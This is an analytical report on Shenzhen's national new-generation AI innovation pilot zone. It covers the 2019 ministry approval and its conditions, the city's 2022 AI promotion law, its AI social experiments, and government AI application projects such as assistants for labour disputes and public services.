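# Shenzhen's National New-Generation AI Innovation and Development Pilot Zone

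## What the ministry approved in 2019 and on what conditions

Shenzhen's national new-generation AI innovation and development pilot zone (国家新一代人工智能创新发展试验区) is a status that China's Ministry of Science and Technology gave the city in a letter dated 17 October 2019. The ministry published the letter the next day, along with letters of the same date for Hangzhou, Hefei and Tianjin. *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives these dates. The pilot zone covers all of Shenzhen, and the status commits the city government to testing uses of AI, and rules for AI, that the ministry may later recommend to the rest of the country.

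The pilot zone programme stems from the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划), issued in 2017 by the State Council (国务院), China's cabinet. The first of the plan's three steps was to bring Chinese AI level with the world's most advanced by 2020 and make the AI industry an important new source of growth. The State Council wanted companies to take the lead in choosing technical routes and setting product standards, while the government handled planning, policy support, safety, market supervision, ethics and law. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates work on the plan through a special office, and it set up the pilot zones partly to find out which policies and regulations would work.

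Chinese governments have long tried reforms in chosen cities before extending them, so that mistakes stay local and officials gain experience running the reforms that work. Shenzhen has played this part for decades as a special economic zone. On 9 August 2019, ten weeks before the approval letter, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council renewed the role in *关于支持深圳建设中国特色社会主义先行示范区的意见* (2019), which made Shenzhen a "demonstration zone" for Chinese socialism. Among other things, they wanted the city to be a model of government under law. This history and new status made Shenzhen a fairly obvious place for a ministry to test AI rules.

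The Ministry of Science and Technology signed the programme's general rules, *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), on 29 August. It published them on 5 September with a goal of about 20 zones by 2023, according to China Daily's *AI innovation to get big boost with pilot zones* (2019). The ministry had already approved Beijing in February and Shanghai in May. On 17 October it approved Shenzhen and three other cities, the first batch after the guidelines came out.

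### What a city needed before it could apply

The ministry wanted cities that already had an AI sector. An applicant city needed universities with AI schools or institutes, high-level laboratories working on basic AI or key technologies, and several strong research teams. It also needed data platforms, big-data and cloud-computing centres, and good mobile and Internet-of-Things networks. Its government had to have an AI plan, a dedicated AI fund, and a body or mechanism for promoting AI.

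The ministry also required a core AI industry above 5 billion yuan (about US$700 million at the time) and related industries above 20 billion yuan. This requirement applied "in principle", which gave the ministry some room for exceptions.

Cities that hosted a "national open innovation platform" got priority. Companies run these platforms, with the ministry's endorsement, for other AI developers to build on. The ministry had just recognized Shenzhen-based Huawei for its basic software and hardware by adding it to the list of platform companies, according to China Daily's *Top 10 open innovation platforms for next generation AI* (2019).

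The minimum of 5 billion yuan looks low beside the current size of Shenzhen's AI industry. *全链自主创新 全域场景落地 深圳人工智能产业加速融入千行百业* (邹, 2026), a report in the city's main daily, put the core AI industry above 220 billion yuan in 2025, more than 44 times the minimum. The comparison is loose because the newspaper does not define "core" and the figure is from six years after the approval.

The entry requirements meant that the ministry chose cities that were ahead in AI to begin with. CSET describes the programme's purpose as expanding the AI industry where it had "already taken firm root". If Shenzhen later outperforms a city without pilot-zone status, the gap may well have existed before Shenzhen was approved.

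### Four tasks for every zone

Every approved pilot zone has the same four tasks. One is to run technology demonstrations, which deploy AI systems in real settings to show that they work and can be used more widely. The Ministry of Science and Technology named fifteen fields for these demonstrations, including manufacturing, farming, finance, housekeeping, and care for the elderly and disabled.

Policy experiments are trials of rules or support measures. Here the ministry listed eight subjects:

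- opening and protecting data
- putting research results to use
- intellectual property
- security management
- recruitment of talent
- finance and taxation
- social security
- international cooperation

A city can decide what to try under each task. Shenzhen's later AI law, 深圳市人民代表大会常务委员会's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), has been in force since 1 November 2022, and its subject fits this task.

The ministry also wanted social experiments, an unusual item. These were to be long-term, multidisciplinary studies of how AI affects incomes, the structure of employment, and the behaviour of people and organisations. The 2019 Guidelines call only for "objective records and scientific assessments", so a study would not need a control group, and a survey of the same workplaces repeated over several years would qualify. The ministry hoped the data would help officials govern a society where AI is widespread.

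The remaining task, infrastructure, covers networks, data centres and computing power, sensors and software for older infrastructure, research bases, and the secure release of public data.

The ministry set a minimum in yuan for admission but no numerical targets for the four tasks. It didn't specify how many demonstrations a zone must run, which rules it must test, what sample size a social experiment needs or when the experiment must be finished. This is reasonable enough in a programme that relies on local invention, but it makes failure hard to establish. A city could run one modest study of AI and jobs and say that it had carried out its social experiment. Zones must report every year and be evaluated, but nothing else in the 2019 Guidelines would give the ministry grounds to dispute that claim.

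### What the ministry asked of Shenzhen in particular

The approval letter (科技部关于支持深圳建设国家新一代人工智能创新发展试验区的函) is where any terms for Shenzhen alone would stand. Two summaries give its gist, and neither reproduces its clauses.

According to CSET, the ministry saw three strengths in Shenzhen: strong research and development capacity, a high concentration of top talent, and a complete production chain, with firms at every stage of making AI products. CSET says the ministry's announcements name each city's advantages and encourage its zone to build on them, so the three strengths are a general direction for the zone's work rather than a list of duties.

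The other summary, *The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, is closer to an instruction. It is an undated appendix to a research preprint and has one sentence on each zone. It describes Shenzhen's priority as using its advantages in research and talent to build an internationally competitive centre of AI innovation, and strengthening "institutional and mechanism innovations". The last phrase would fit Shenzhen's history of testing rules.

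However, the appendix's entry for Shenzhen may paraphrase the general rules rather than the city's letter. Tianjin's entry appears to do so. It gives Tianjin the priority of coordinating AI development across China's eastern, central, western and northeastern regions, which is an odd task for a single city, and the 2019 Guidelines use nearly the same words as a principle for placing zones around the country.

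The ministry's letters to other cities cannot substitute for its letter to Shenzhen. It wanted Hangzhou to lead Zhejiang province's shift to a digital economy and help integrate the Yangtze River Delta, according to *Hangzhou approved as pilot area for artificial intelligence* (2019), a notice on that city's official website, and Shenzhen is in neither place. For Shenzhen, the three strengths are reasonably well established, and the aim of an internationally competitive centre somewhat less so. Neither summary shows whether the ministry also assigned the city specific industries, rules to test or a deadline for testing them.

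### From city plan to ministry decision

A city that wanted the status first drafted a construction plan covering its starting conditions, approach, goals, planned work and safeguards. The provincial government, which for Shenzhen was Guangdong's, reviewed the plan before it went to the ministry. The ministry then convened a panel, mainly of members of two national committees, one for AI strategy and one for AI governance, and specialists from universities, research institutes and companies. The ministry considered the panel's comments and its own plan for where zones should go, then announced its decision.

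Shenzhen's location was an advantage because the ministry wanted the zones to serve the country's major regional strategies, and one of the four it named was the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau Greater Bay Area, which includes Shenzhen.

Shenzhen's letter came six weeks after the 2019 Guidelines were published. That left very little time for a city draft, a provincial review, an expert panel and a ministerial decision for four cities at once, so the cities had most likely begun their plans before the rules appeared.

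After approval, the local government has to carry out the work in accordance with its construction plan, so much of what Shenzhen undertook to do should be in that plan, whatever the letter added. The construction plan is easy to confuse with the city's 2019–2023 action plan for new-generation AI, the only document listed under Shenzhen in a compilation of pilot-zone policies by the industrial-policy institute 斯百德产业政策研究院 (2022). For Tianjin, Hangzhou and Hefei, the compilation has documents with the pilot zone in their titles. Shenzhen's action plan is a general AI plan of the kind a city had to have before it could apply, so a project that appears in it may be something the city meant to do even without the pilot zone.

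### What the ministry offered in return

The Ministry of Science and Technology promised to support the zones "through policies and resources" but named no sum. Local governments were to increase their own investment in the zone, design suitable policies and bring in companies. Since a city needed a dedicated AI fund to qualify, it had to put up money before approval and more afterwards.

CSET says that central and local governments give the zones financial support, among other benefits, but it does not state the amount or separate the ministry's share from the city's. Neither summary of Shenzhen's letter mentions a grant.

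The status did give cities a way into later programmes. In August 2022 the ministry began supporting ten model uses of AI, including smart ports, smart factories, self-driving, medical diagnosis and courts. 新华社's *科技部首批支持建设十个人工智能示范应用场景* (2022) reported that the ministry would rely mainly on the pilot zones for this work and that they could recommend projects to it directly. The ministry would vet the proposals, decide which to back and publicise those that met its standard. This gave the zones an advantage, but provincial science departments could recommend projects too.

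The ministry also offered the zones influence over policy elsewhere. Each zone was to propose measures that other places could use, and the ministry would refine them and present them as national examples. Vice Minister Li Meng described the arrangement at a press conference in May 2020. According to Xinhua's *China promotes local AI pilot zones* (2020), the state was relying on local governments to carry out the demonstrations, policy pilots and social experiments.

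### The 2020 revision

The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020) replaced the 2019 Guidelines thirteen months after the ministry signed them. The new text is dated 29 September 2020 and took effect on the day of issue. Its covering notice makes no exception for zones that the ministry had already approved, so Shenzhen, which entered under the 2019 rules, has spent most of its time as a pilot zone under the 2020 rules.

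The 2020 version still defines a pilot zone by its technology demonstrations, policy tests and social experiments, and keeps the goal of about 20 zones by 2023. The primary focus is still to integrate AI deeply with the economy and society, as in 2019, but zones should now also work towards solving major problems in AI science and technology and in bringing AI to market. The ministry also wanted zones to draw research, industry and finance together, explore ways of building a "smart society", and support the modernisation of national governance. The notice uses the term "substantive development" (内涵式发展), a stock phrase in Chinese policy for growth in quality over growth in size.

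Under the 2019 wording, a city could do well by spreading existing AI through its hospitals, factories and offices. The emphasis changed in the 2020 wording, under which the ministry also expects a city to contribute to the technology. This suits Shenzhen, which the ministry had praised for its research and production chain.

*The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence* lists 18 zones, which would mean the programme stopped slightly short of its target. The ministry approved the last three on that list, Zhengzhou, Shenyang and Harbin, in November 2021.

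### The other pilot zone

In the same month, October 2019, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave Shenzhen a second title with an almost identical English name, national AI innovation and application pilot zone (国家人工智能创新应用先导区), or application pilot zone for short. Zhou (2019) reported the approval in *Jinan-Qingdao and Shenzhen to Build AI Application Pilot Zone after Shanghai* on 19 October, two days after the date of the science ministry's letter. In Chinese, the science ministry's title ends in 试验区 (experimental zone) and the industry ministry's in 先导区 (leading or pioneering zone), but English reports tend to call both "AI pilot zones".

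The application pilot zone is an industrial programme. According to Zhou, Shenzhen's zone focuses on smart chips, drones, connected cars and robots, as well as medicine, finance, supply chains, transport and manufacturing. Xinhua's *Shanghai building China's first pilot zone for AI application* (2019) lists three tasks for the first such zone, in Shanghai's Pudong district, which were to establish a cluster of core AI companies, promote the use of AI, and build a support system for innovation. The science ministry's programme also promotes the use of AI, but it includes social experiments, which are not among Pudong's tasks.

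The two ministries' lists of places overlap only partly. Xinhua reported that the industry ministry had eight application pilot zones by February 2021, including a joint one for Jinan and Qingdao. Qingdao is not among the science ministry's 18, and Hefei, approved by letter on the same day as Shenzhen, was not among the industry ministry's eight.

When China launched a pilot programme for reviewing the ethics of AI in 2026, it began with provincial-level regions that have application pilot zones, according to an interview in China Daily. Guangdong qualifies because Shenzhen and Guangzhou hold that title, which comes from the industry ministry. The science ministry's title would not have been enough.

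Shenzhen received the two designations within days of each other. 王 (2026), in *深圳新目标！到2028年AI核心产业规模超3000亿元*, an article on the city's new AI targets, described Shenzhen in September 2026 as still building both. Both designations call for wider use of AI, so the timing of a change in the city's AI industry cannot be used to separate their effects.

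## The AI rules that Shenzhen has tried out

Shenzhen's main policy experiment since 2019 is a law, the Regulations for the Promotion of the AI Industry (the Shenzhen AI Regulations). The standing committee of the city's people's congress released a draft on 14 July 2021 and took public comments until 30 July, according to China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The committee passed the final text on 30 August 2022. The law was China's first local regulation dedicated to boosting AI development, according to the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China’s artificial intelligence hub with special guideline*.

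Most of the 73 articles promote the industry. They deal with research funding, data centres, land, recruitment and the use of AI by public bodies, and together they touch on most of the eight subjects that the science ministry had listed for policy experiments. The rules on how companies must behave are mainly in the ten articles of Chapter 6. An official interpretation of the law, included in CSET's English translation, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), sums up the approach as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation".

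### Risk levels and product trials

Article 66 requires the city government and its departments to practise graded supervision, in which how strictly they treat an AI application depends on its risk level, its setting and how far its effects reach. High-risk applications need risk warnings and an advance assessment. Low-risk and moderate-risk applications need only disclosure in advance and tracking afterwards. The law neither defines the three levels nor gives examples of them. The city government was to write separate measures on graded supervision later.

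Article 44 covers new kinds of AI products that have no Chinese national or local standard. Without one, officials and buyers have little to check a product against. Its maker may still run tests, experiments or pilot projects if the product is low-risk and meets advanced international standards or specifications. The permission doesn't extend to areas involving national security, the public interest or citizens' personal safety.

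Articles 44 and 66 fit together awkwardly because the distinction between low and moderate risk determines whether a company may use the trial route under Article 44 but does not affect the kind of supervision a product gets under Article 66.

| Risk level | Trial without a Chinese standard (Article 44) | Supervision (Article 66) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Allowed if the product meets advanced international standards and no exception applies | Disclosure in advance, tracking afterwards |
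| Moderate | No permission under this article | Disclosure in advance, tracking afterwards |
| High | No permission under this article | Assessment in advance and risk warning |

Imagine a care-home robot that reminds residents to take their pills and calls a nurse when its camera detects a fall. If China has no national or local standard for such a robot, but the robot meets a demanding international one, it satisfies the part of Article 44 about standards. Article 42 also provides for support for AI that protects the interests of elderly people.

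The exception for personal safety is harder to apply. The robot moves among frail people, and if it fails to detect a fall, someone could lie on the floor for hours. On a broad reading, that risk rules out a trial under Article 44. On a narrow reading, the exception covers only products that can themselves cause serious injury, such as self-driving cars, whereas this robot only adds to the care that nurses already give. The text supports either reading, but the broad one would exclude a great many physical products, which seems odd for an article meant to let new products in.

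If the exception doesn't rule the robot out, someone has to decide whether it is low-risk, and the factors in Article 66 conflict. Ten robots in one care home affect few people, but the residents are vulnerable and the camera films them where they live. One official could reasonably rate the risk low, which would let the maker go ahead with the trial. Another could reasonably rate it moderate, and the maker would lose the trial permission. A third, worried mostly about missed falls, might rate it high, and the maker would face an assessment in advance. The law names no office to make this ruling and sets no deadline for it.

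According to the official interpretation, the city meant to base its new product access system on graded supervision. Article 44 therefore depends on the separate measures under Article 66, or at least on a working list of what counts as low-risk.

### Ethics, explanations and prohibited conduct

Article 65 requires the city government to set up a municipal AI ethics committee. The committee's job is to develop ethical and security norms, study how data and algorithms affect matters such as information rights and employment, and publish guidelines, white papers and examples of good company practice. It should also assess and supervise how companies follow the norms. Its listed duties do not explicitly include fining companies or withdrawing products.

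The Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, the city department in charge of developing the AI industry, handles the committee's daily work. People who want to report a violation of the ethical norms are supposed to go to this bureau or to an industry association. The bureau presumably knows the companies better than any other department, but it isn't an obvious choice for policing them because its job includes helping them grow.

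Article 71 covers algorithms used in public decision-making and in commercial fields that involve the public interest. Providers have to explain these algorithms in terms the public can easily understand. An algorithm that ranks applicants for public housing would clearly fall under this rule. A shopping app's recommendations might, but the law does not define the public interest. It also does not specify how detailed an explanation has to be, or whether a person turned down by an algorithm can demand an explanation of their own case.

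Under Article 72, anyone who develops or applies AI must assess the possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. The article then bans seven kinds of conduct:

- offering products or services that endanger national security or the public interest
- violating privacy or rights over personal information
- offering products or services that endanger physical or mental health
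- discriminating against users by race, gender, nationality, ethnicity or religious belief
- using algorithms for price discrimination, consumer fraud or similar abuses based on users' habits, preferences and ability to pay
- using deep synthesis, the technology behind deepfakes, for prohibited purposes
- breaking other laws or ethical and security norms

Two of these bans, on deep synthesis and on breaking other rules, rely on other texts to define what is forbidden. Article 72 refers violators to the Civil Code and to national laws on security, personal information and consumer protection, and the city added no fines of its own. The seven bans probably changed little for a company that already obeyed national law. The duty to assess harm could mean more work, but the law does not require the company to send the assessment to anyone.

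### What the city has put into practice

There appears to be no public record that Shenzhen formed the ethics committee or that the committee issued guidelines or white papers. The city's November 2024 plan for governing the ethics of science and technology would have been a natural place to mention the committee, but it does not. The plan instead set up a general coordination mechanism for all the sciences, with an office in the science and technology innovation bureau and a panel of expert advisers. The science bureau leads on AI research and the industry bureau on the AI industry. This is fairly good evidence that no municipal AI ethics committee was operating two years after the law took effect, although a committee that existed only on paper could have been left out of the plan.

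Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies do much of the reviewing under the 2024 plan. Those that study sensitive questions in AI, medicine or the life sciences must have their own ethics committees and register them on a national platform. Officials can stop a project that violates the rules, recover its funding and bar the people responsible from publicly funded research for a time. These sanctions are stronger than any in the 2022 law. The plan cites central, ministerial and provincial documents on science ethics as its basis, but not the Shenzhen AI Regulations.

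National rules have since come to cover more of the committee's area of responsibility. On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures for reviewing the ethics of AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). The measures apply to research and development that may put human rights, public safety, health or the environment at risk, according to CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development*. The national system already relied on institutions to review their own work, which may be one reason a separate city committee came to seem unnecessary.

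No published version of the separate measures on graded supervision has come to light either, and the city's later plans suggest that none exists. In its 2024 ethics plan, Shenzhen still intended to "explore" (探索) a system of review and supervision graded by risk. In its five-year plan for 2026–2030, which the municipal people's congress approved on 11 February 2026, the city again promised to explore a "graded, categorised and differentiated" model for supervising AI. Article 66, which had taken effect more than three years earlier, uses the same three adjectives. Chinese plans sometimes use "explore" for things that already exist in part, so individual departments may have been sorting applications by risk informally, but a company with a product like the care-home robot would still have had no published criteria to consult.

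It is harder to tell whether any product has entered a trial under Article 44. The article creates no register or application procedure, so a company could run a trial under it without leaving a record. Neither the AI section of the five-year plan nor the city's 2025–2026 action plan for AI names a product that entered a trial this way. The law requires the industry bureau to publish a report on the AI industry development plan in the first half of every year, but the bureau does not have to count trials in it.

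Article 2 of the law defines AI as the use of computers, or equipment they control, to simulate, extend or expand human intelligence by sensing the environment, acquiring knowledge and drawing inferences. The industry bureau uses a matching definition in its 2026 rules for AI subsidies. Article 9 required the city to develop statistical categories for the AI industry. According to the official interpretation, China had no uniform standard at the time for counting AI companies or their output. Standards varied from place to place, and Shenzhen's own departments had no authoritative one. Figures for the size of the city's AI industry in 2019 and later years may therefore not be comparable.

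### How much the law owes to the pilot zone

The official interpretation of the law mentions the pilot zone only as something that the law would support. Among the reasons it lists for legislating is to make Shenzhen a world-leading base for the AI industry and so support the zone's construction. The first reason it gives, however, is a plan for comprehensive reform in Shenzhen from 2020 to 2025. The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued this plan in October 2020, as part of the "demonstration zone" for Chinese socialism that the city had become the year before. The plan required Shenzhen to take the lead in exploring new fields, including AI, self-driving vehicles, big data and biomedicine. According to the interpretation, it was "necessary" to use the city's special legislative power to carry out this requirement.

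Shenzhen gained that special power before either policy, in 1992, when the standing committee of China's national legislature authorised it to make regulations for its special economic zone. Ordinary local regulations must not conflict with national law, but special economic zone regulations can depart from the detailed provisions of national laws and administrative regulations within the zone, as long as they follow the constitution and the basic principles of those laws and regulations. Article 1 of the Shenzhen AI Regulations uses this formula. The Chinese text bases the law on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of national laws and administrative regulations, but the English translation omits those two words.

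This power matters most when an experiment needs an exemption from a national rule. The city made little visible use of it in Chapter 6, which leaves punishment to national law. Article 44 comes closer to using it by allowing trials where standards are lacking, but the city excluded the sensitive areas in advance. Shenzhen had already held the power for 27 years when the science ministry approved the pilot zone, so the power did not come from pilot-zone status.

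The timing is weak evidence that the reform plan, rather than the ministry's approval letter, prompted the draft. The city released the draft nine months after the plan and 21 months after the letter, but work on it could have begun before the plan came out in October 2020.

On 4 July 2020, less than nine months after the pilot zone was approved, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city government jointly issued an action plan for science and technology in Shenzhen. They treated AI mainly as a field for research platforms and technical breakthroughs, and as a tool for running a smart city. They supported trial reforms of the science system, with a mechanism for tolerating honest mistakes, and the ministry promised to evaluate progress at a suitable time. They did not mention the pilot zone or any rules for AI in the plan. If the ministry had been counting on Shenzhen to produce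 an AI law under the pilot zone, the plan would have been an obvious place to bring it up.

Article 67 of the law is the best evidence of the pilot zone's influence. It directs the city to run AI social experiments, which are one of the four tasks of every pilot zone and unusual in a law promoting an industry. The reform plan's list of fields, by contrast, matches the city's legislation on subjects other than AI. The list includes self-driving vehicles, and Shenzhen has a special economic zone law on connected vehicles, which the standing committee amended on 25 May 2026.

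Shenzhen would probably have passed some kind of AI law without the pilot zone. It already had the power to legislate, and the reform plan contained an instruction from a higher level than a ministry. The zone more likely shaped parts of the law, especially Article 67.

### Rules and subsidies since 2025

The city's industry bureau issued an action plan for 2025–2026 on 3 March 2025 to make Shenzhen an "AI pioneer city". Laoyaoba (2025), a trade news site, described the plan as a step towards building both the pilot zone and the industry ministry's application pilot zone. Neither zone's name appears in the plan's 18 items as the site reproduced them.

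The vast majority of those items offer support. The bureau promised vouchers for training AI models, free computing power for start-ups in government-funded centres, incubators with rent-free space, and subsidised interest on loans. It wanted the city to have more than 3,000 AI companies by 2026, including over ten "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least US$1 billion), and the industry to grow by more than 20% a year.

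The plan adds little on governance and sets no comparable targets for it. The city would guide companies through registering large AI models and encourage companies, universities and research institutes to take compliance seriously. It would also explore graded management of cross-border data and try out "negative lists" for certain fields, which name the kinds of data subject to export restrictions. The cross-border data trials are a real policy experiment, and Shenzhen is a sensible place for them because it is next to Hong Kong. The 18 items leave out both graded supervision of AI itself and the ethics committee.

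The five-year plan's section on AI is again mostly about building the industry. It sets 2030 targets of more than 8,000 open public datasets and over 150 exaflops of available computing power, and it mentions neither pilot-zone title. The plan's governance proposals are spread across other chapters. The public safety chapter, which includes graded supervision, also calls for controls on algorithmic discrimination, addictive design, and "information cocoons", meaning feeds that show people only what they already like. Article 72 bans discrimination and products that harm mental health, but it does not name addictive design or information cocoons.

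In its chapter on reform, the city plans to write market-access rules for AI and to explore "sandbox" supervision for AI, robots, drones and connected cars. In a sandbox, companies try out products under official supervision while some of the usual rules are relaxed. This resembles Article 44, but drones and cars can injure people, so a sandbox for them would cover personal safety, which Article 44 excludes. The hypothetical care-home robot might have a better chance in such a sandbox, depending on the city's entry rules.

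Shenzhen also wants to explore how AI-assisted medical equipment can gain approval for use. The five-year plan lists this under the comprehensive reform pilot, which dates back to the October 2020 reform plan. The city also intends to make full use of its special legislative power by passing more laws for emerging fields, including short laws on narrow problems. A short law could define the risk levels that Article 66 left undefined, but the five-year plan gives no date for this.

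## City AI projects and research on their social effects

The ministry expects every pilot zone to run social experiments, which are long-term studies of AI's effects. Article 67 of the Shenzhen AI Regulations makes this a standing duty of the city's science and technology department, which must organise the experiments and keep accumulating data. In CSET's translation, the article also adds social psychology and social equity to the ministry's list of subjects.

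Article 67 separately requires the industry department, with other departments, to monitor the development of AI, study its overall effect on the economy and society, and promptly adjust industrial policy. The science department runs the experiments, but the article doesn't require it to share its findings with the industry department, which is in charge of changing policy. The article also doesn't require either department to publish the findings. It sets no sample size or deadline. The duty has no end date, so it would continue if the ministry ended the pilot zones.

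### The studies that the city offered to fund

The best evidence that Shenzhen acted on this duty is the city government's 2023 call for projects, *2023年度人工智能社会实验项目申报选题*. The city offered to fund social experiments on AI in schools, AI in universities, and AI in the labour market. Each project would last two years and receive up to 2 million yuan (roughly US$280,000).

The schools project has the strongest design. Researchers had to create AI-based trial courses and run a controlled experiment with separate groups of pupils, measuring the effects on pupils' interest in learning, ability, study habits, psychological qualities, and how well they acquire and use knowledge. The city did not specify how researchers should form the groups. If enthusiastic teachers volunteer their classes for the AI course, those classes may do better for reasons unrelated to AI.

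The city called for a social experiment on how AI affects university teachers, administrators and students, with outcomes ranging from research pressure to students' friendships. It did not specify a control group, which would have been hard to find because by 2023 any student could use an AI chatbot without the university's help.

The labour-market project would recruit workers from different industries, occupations and posts to study their willingness to change careers, their choice of jobs, how they improve their skills and how they work. It would also ask them about discrimination in job opportunities, privacy and safety at work. The city again specified no comparison group. It also left out pay and the number of jobs, although Article 67 covers both income and the structure of employment. A team could meet the terms with repeated questionnaires about workers' worries over AI, without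 finding out whether any had lost work to it.

Guangzhou, a nearby city with its own pilot zone, set stricter requirements than Shenzhen in its 2022 call for social experiments. It offered 1.25 million yuan for each three-year project and set minimum sample sizes. A study of AI in manufacturing had to cover at least five companies and 500 people, and examine total employment, demand for different kinds of workers, and employees' incomes. Shenzhen offered more money per project but set no minimum sample size for any of its three projects.

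Web searches for the projects that Shenzhen funded, their university partners and their results found only the 2023 call, so there are no samples or findings to report. Researchers may still have done the work. The searches did not cover preprint archives, the medical database PubMed or news coverage, where a finished study could easily be, and a two-year project from the 2023 call may have ended too recently for its results to be out.

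### Demonstrations for the ministry and the city

Technology demonstrations are much better documented. In August 2022, the science ministry began supporting ten model uses of AI through the pilot zones, in settings including farms, mines, ports, factories and courts. According to Xinhua, the ministry wanted to build on results from national research projects and involve the companies that run national open innovation platforms, such as Huawei.

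Shenzhen had plausible candidates for several of the ten types of use in the ministry's announcement, including its port, factories and courts. But the ministry named no winning cities, so it is unclear from the announcement whether it chose a Shenzhen project. The ministry's stated aim was to produce model uses that other places could copy, and a project could do that without anyone studying its effects on workers.

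Under its own programme, the Shenzhen government publishes "City + AI" lists of AI products that its departments want companies to develop. The fourth list, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, and the fifth, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第五批）*, each contain 50 uses of AI in government, and the fifth also has 30 at state-owned companies. Neither list is dated, but the fourth cites figures from October 2024 and the fifth probably came out in 2025.

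Most entries are plans that describe a problem, a proposed system and the benefits the department expects, but a few cover systems already in use. The housing bureau, for example, reported that by October 2024 its AI system for checking building designs had reviewed 377 projects with a total floor area of more than 7 million square metres.

The city's slogan for this work is "experiment first, then real combat" (先实验、再实战). "Experiment" here means a product trial, not a social experiment. Companies get access to government data and real workplaces, and a city innovation centre provides computing power and testing.

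The city also offers more money for products than for studies. The Shenzhen government's *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025), a guide to grants for government AI, sets a maximum of 5 million yuan for a single product in real use, two and a half times the maximum for a social experiment in the 2023 call. The city scores products on practicality, novelty and how easily others can copy them. As evidence, it accepts performance and security tests, along with user reports organised by the department that wanted the product. Developers therefore have good reason to measure how well a product works, but no financial reason to study what happens to the clerks who used to do the task.

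### An assistant for labour disputes

The first entry on the fifth list is a labour-dispute assistant for the city's human resources bureau, which wanted it to serve about 500,000 parties to disputes and their representatives. At any hour, users could ask for legal advice, read about similar cases, learn how to file a claim and have the assistant draft a document for arbitration. A second system would help officials monitor important cases, spot risks and supervise hearings.

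The 500,000 figure is the size of the intended audience, not a count of users or a research sample. The bureau expected the two systems to make dispute handling significantly more efficient and fair, but it set no numerical target for efficiency or fairness and did not define fairness.

On the fourth list, the same bureau had wanted an AI system to review filings, suggest similar cases and draft rulings for arbitrators. The target was to make both reading files and writing rulings 30% more efficient. If the city builds both systems, AI could help write both the courier's claim and the arbitrator's decision.

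This could well help her, since she is less likely than her employer to have a lawyer. But employers are parties to disputes too, and a large company with dozens of cases a year would have more practice in getting useful answers from the assistant. The bureau's efficiency measure would not show which side gained from faster rulings. The arbitrators' system might produce some better evidence, because the bureau also wanted it to link arbitration and court records and analyse how consistent their decisions are.

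### An assistant for government services

The first entry on the fourth list is an assistant that answers questions about government services and helps people apply for them in the same conversation. The city's government services and data bureau wanted it to cover every public service and every power on the city's official list. The bureau set targets of more than 90% for both answer accuracy and user approval. It also wanted the assistant to identify at least 95% of users' needs correctly and reduce enquiries to 12345, the government hotline.

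An assistant can meet a 90% average accuracy target while answering most unusual questions incorrectly. For example, of 1,000 questions, 900 might be routine and 100 might concern unusual cases, such as a migrant family with incomplete papers that needs a school place. An assistant that correctly answers 98% of the routine questions and 30% of the unusual ones gives 882 + 30 = 912 correct answers. Its accuracy is 91.2%, but 70 of the 100 people with unusual cases receive a wrong answer.

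User approval ratings may leave out people who give up on the assistant and go to a service hall, and people who do rate it may not yet know that its answer was wrong. A fall in hotline enquiries could mean that people found what they needed or that they stopped asking. None of these figures would show whether hotline staff kept their jobs.

These are sensible targets for deciding whether a product works. Measuring social effects would take other data, most of which government offices could collect:

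| Effect | Labour-dispute assistant | Government-services assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Posts, hours and pay of advisers and case staff | Posts, hours and pay of hotline and counter staff |
| Fairness | Awards and settlements for workers with and without lawyers | Errors and refused applications by age, disability and residence status |
| Behaviour | Whether more people file claims, settle early or give up | Whether people claim benefits they used to miss, or stop seeking help |

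The city would also need a comparison. It could introduce an assistant in some districts a year before the others, record the same data everywhere, and see whether the early districts changed more. Without this comparison, a rise in settlements might be due to a better economy.

### Targets that come closer to social effects

Some departments set targets for effects on the public. The police wanted AI video patrols to reduce incidents such as street fights and missing persons by at least 30% from the year before. A group of hospitals wanted AI-drafted medical records to halve the rate of medical errors and disputes. Meeting these targets would benefit the public, but year-to-year changes could have many causes other than AI, and the entries list no comparison group.

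Other projects set targets for labour. The traffic police expected AI call handling to free a third of the officers who deal with incident reports to work on serious accidents and complex cases. This is closer to an employment effect than an accuracy score is, but it is still an estimate of staff time saved. Personnel records would be needed to show where the officers went.

The human resources bureau wanted AI to help score interviews in recruitment exams, with an expected "consistency rate" of 90%. This probably means agreement with human examiners, in which case a system that copied the examiners' prejudices would score well. A fairness study would have to compare equally qualified candidates from different groups and perhaps track how those hired performed on the job.

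The veterans' affairs bureau had perhaps the most direct chance to measure employment. On the fifth list, it proposed a job-matching and business-advice service for about 400,000 veterans and 4,000 companies. Its targets were at least a 30% gain in service efficiency, a 40% gain in success at connecting veterans with resources for starting a business, and 90% user satisfaction. The targets did not include how many veterans found a job, how long they kept it or what they earned.

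### What is in use

State media report that some AI systems in the courts and public services are past the planning stage. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court was using an AI-assisted trial system by February 2025, according to *Shenzhen, a rising pioneer in AI* (2025), an article in the local state-run newspaper Shenzhen Daily. *How China's Shenzhen is transforming into an AI-powered city* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, described the system as China's first AI model for judicial proceedings and reported that the court was piloting AI assistance throughout the trial process.

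The fifth "City + AI" list supports the claim that the court has a working model, because the court planned to build new tools on it. One would search entire case files and check documents for judges, and another would research difficult legal questions and help make rulings more uniform. Uniform rulings can be fairer, but if the AI system misinterprets a law, the same mistake could spread to many cases. The court could check for this by tracking how often judges reject the system's suggestions and how often higher courts overturn the resulting judgments.

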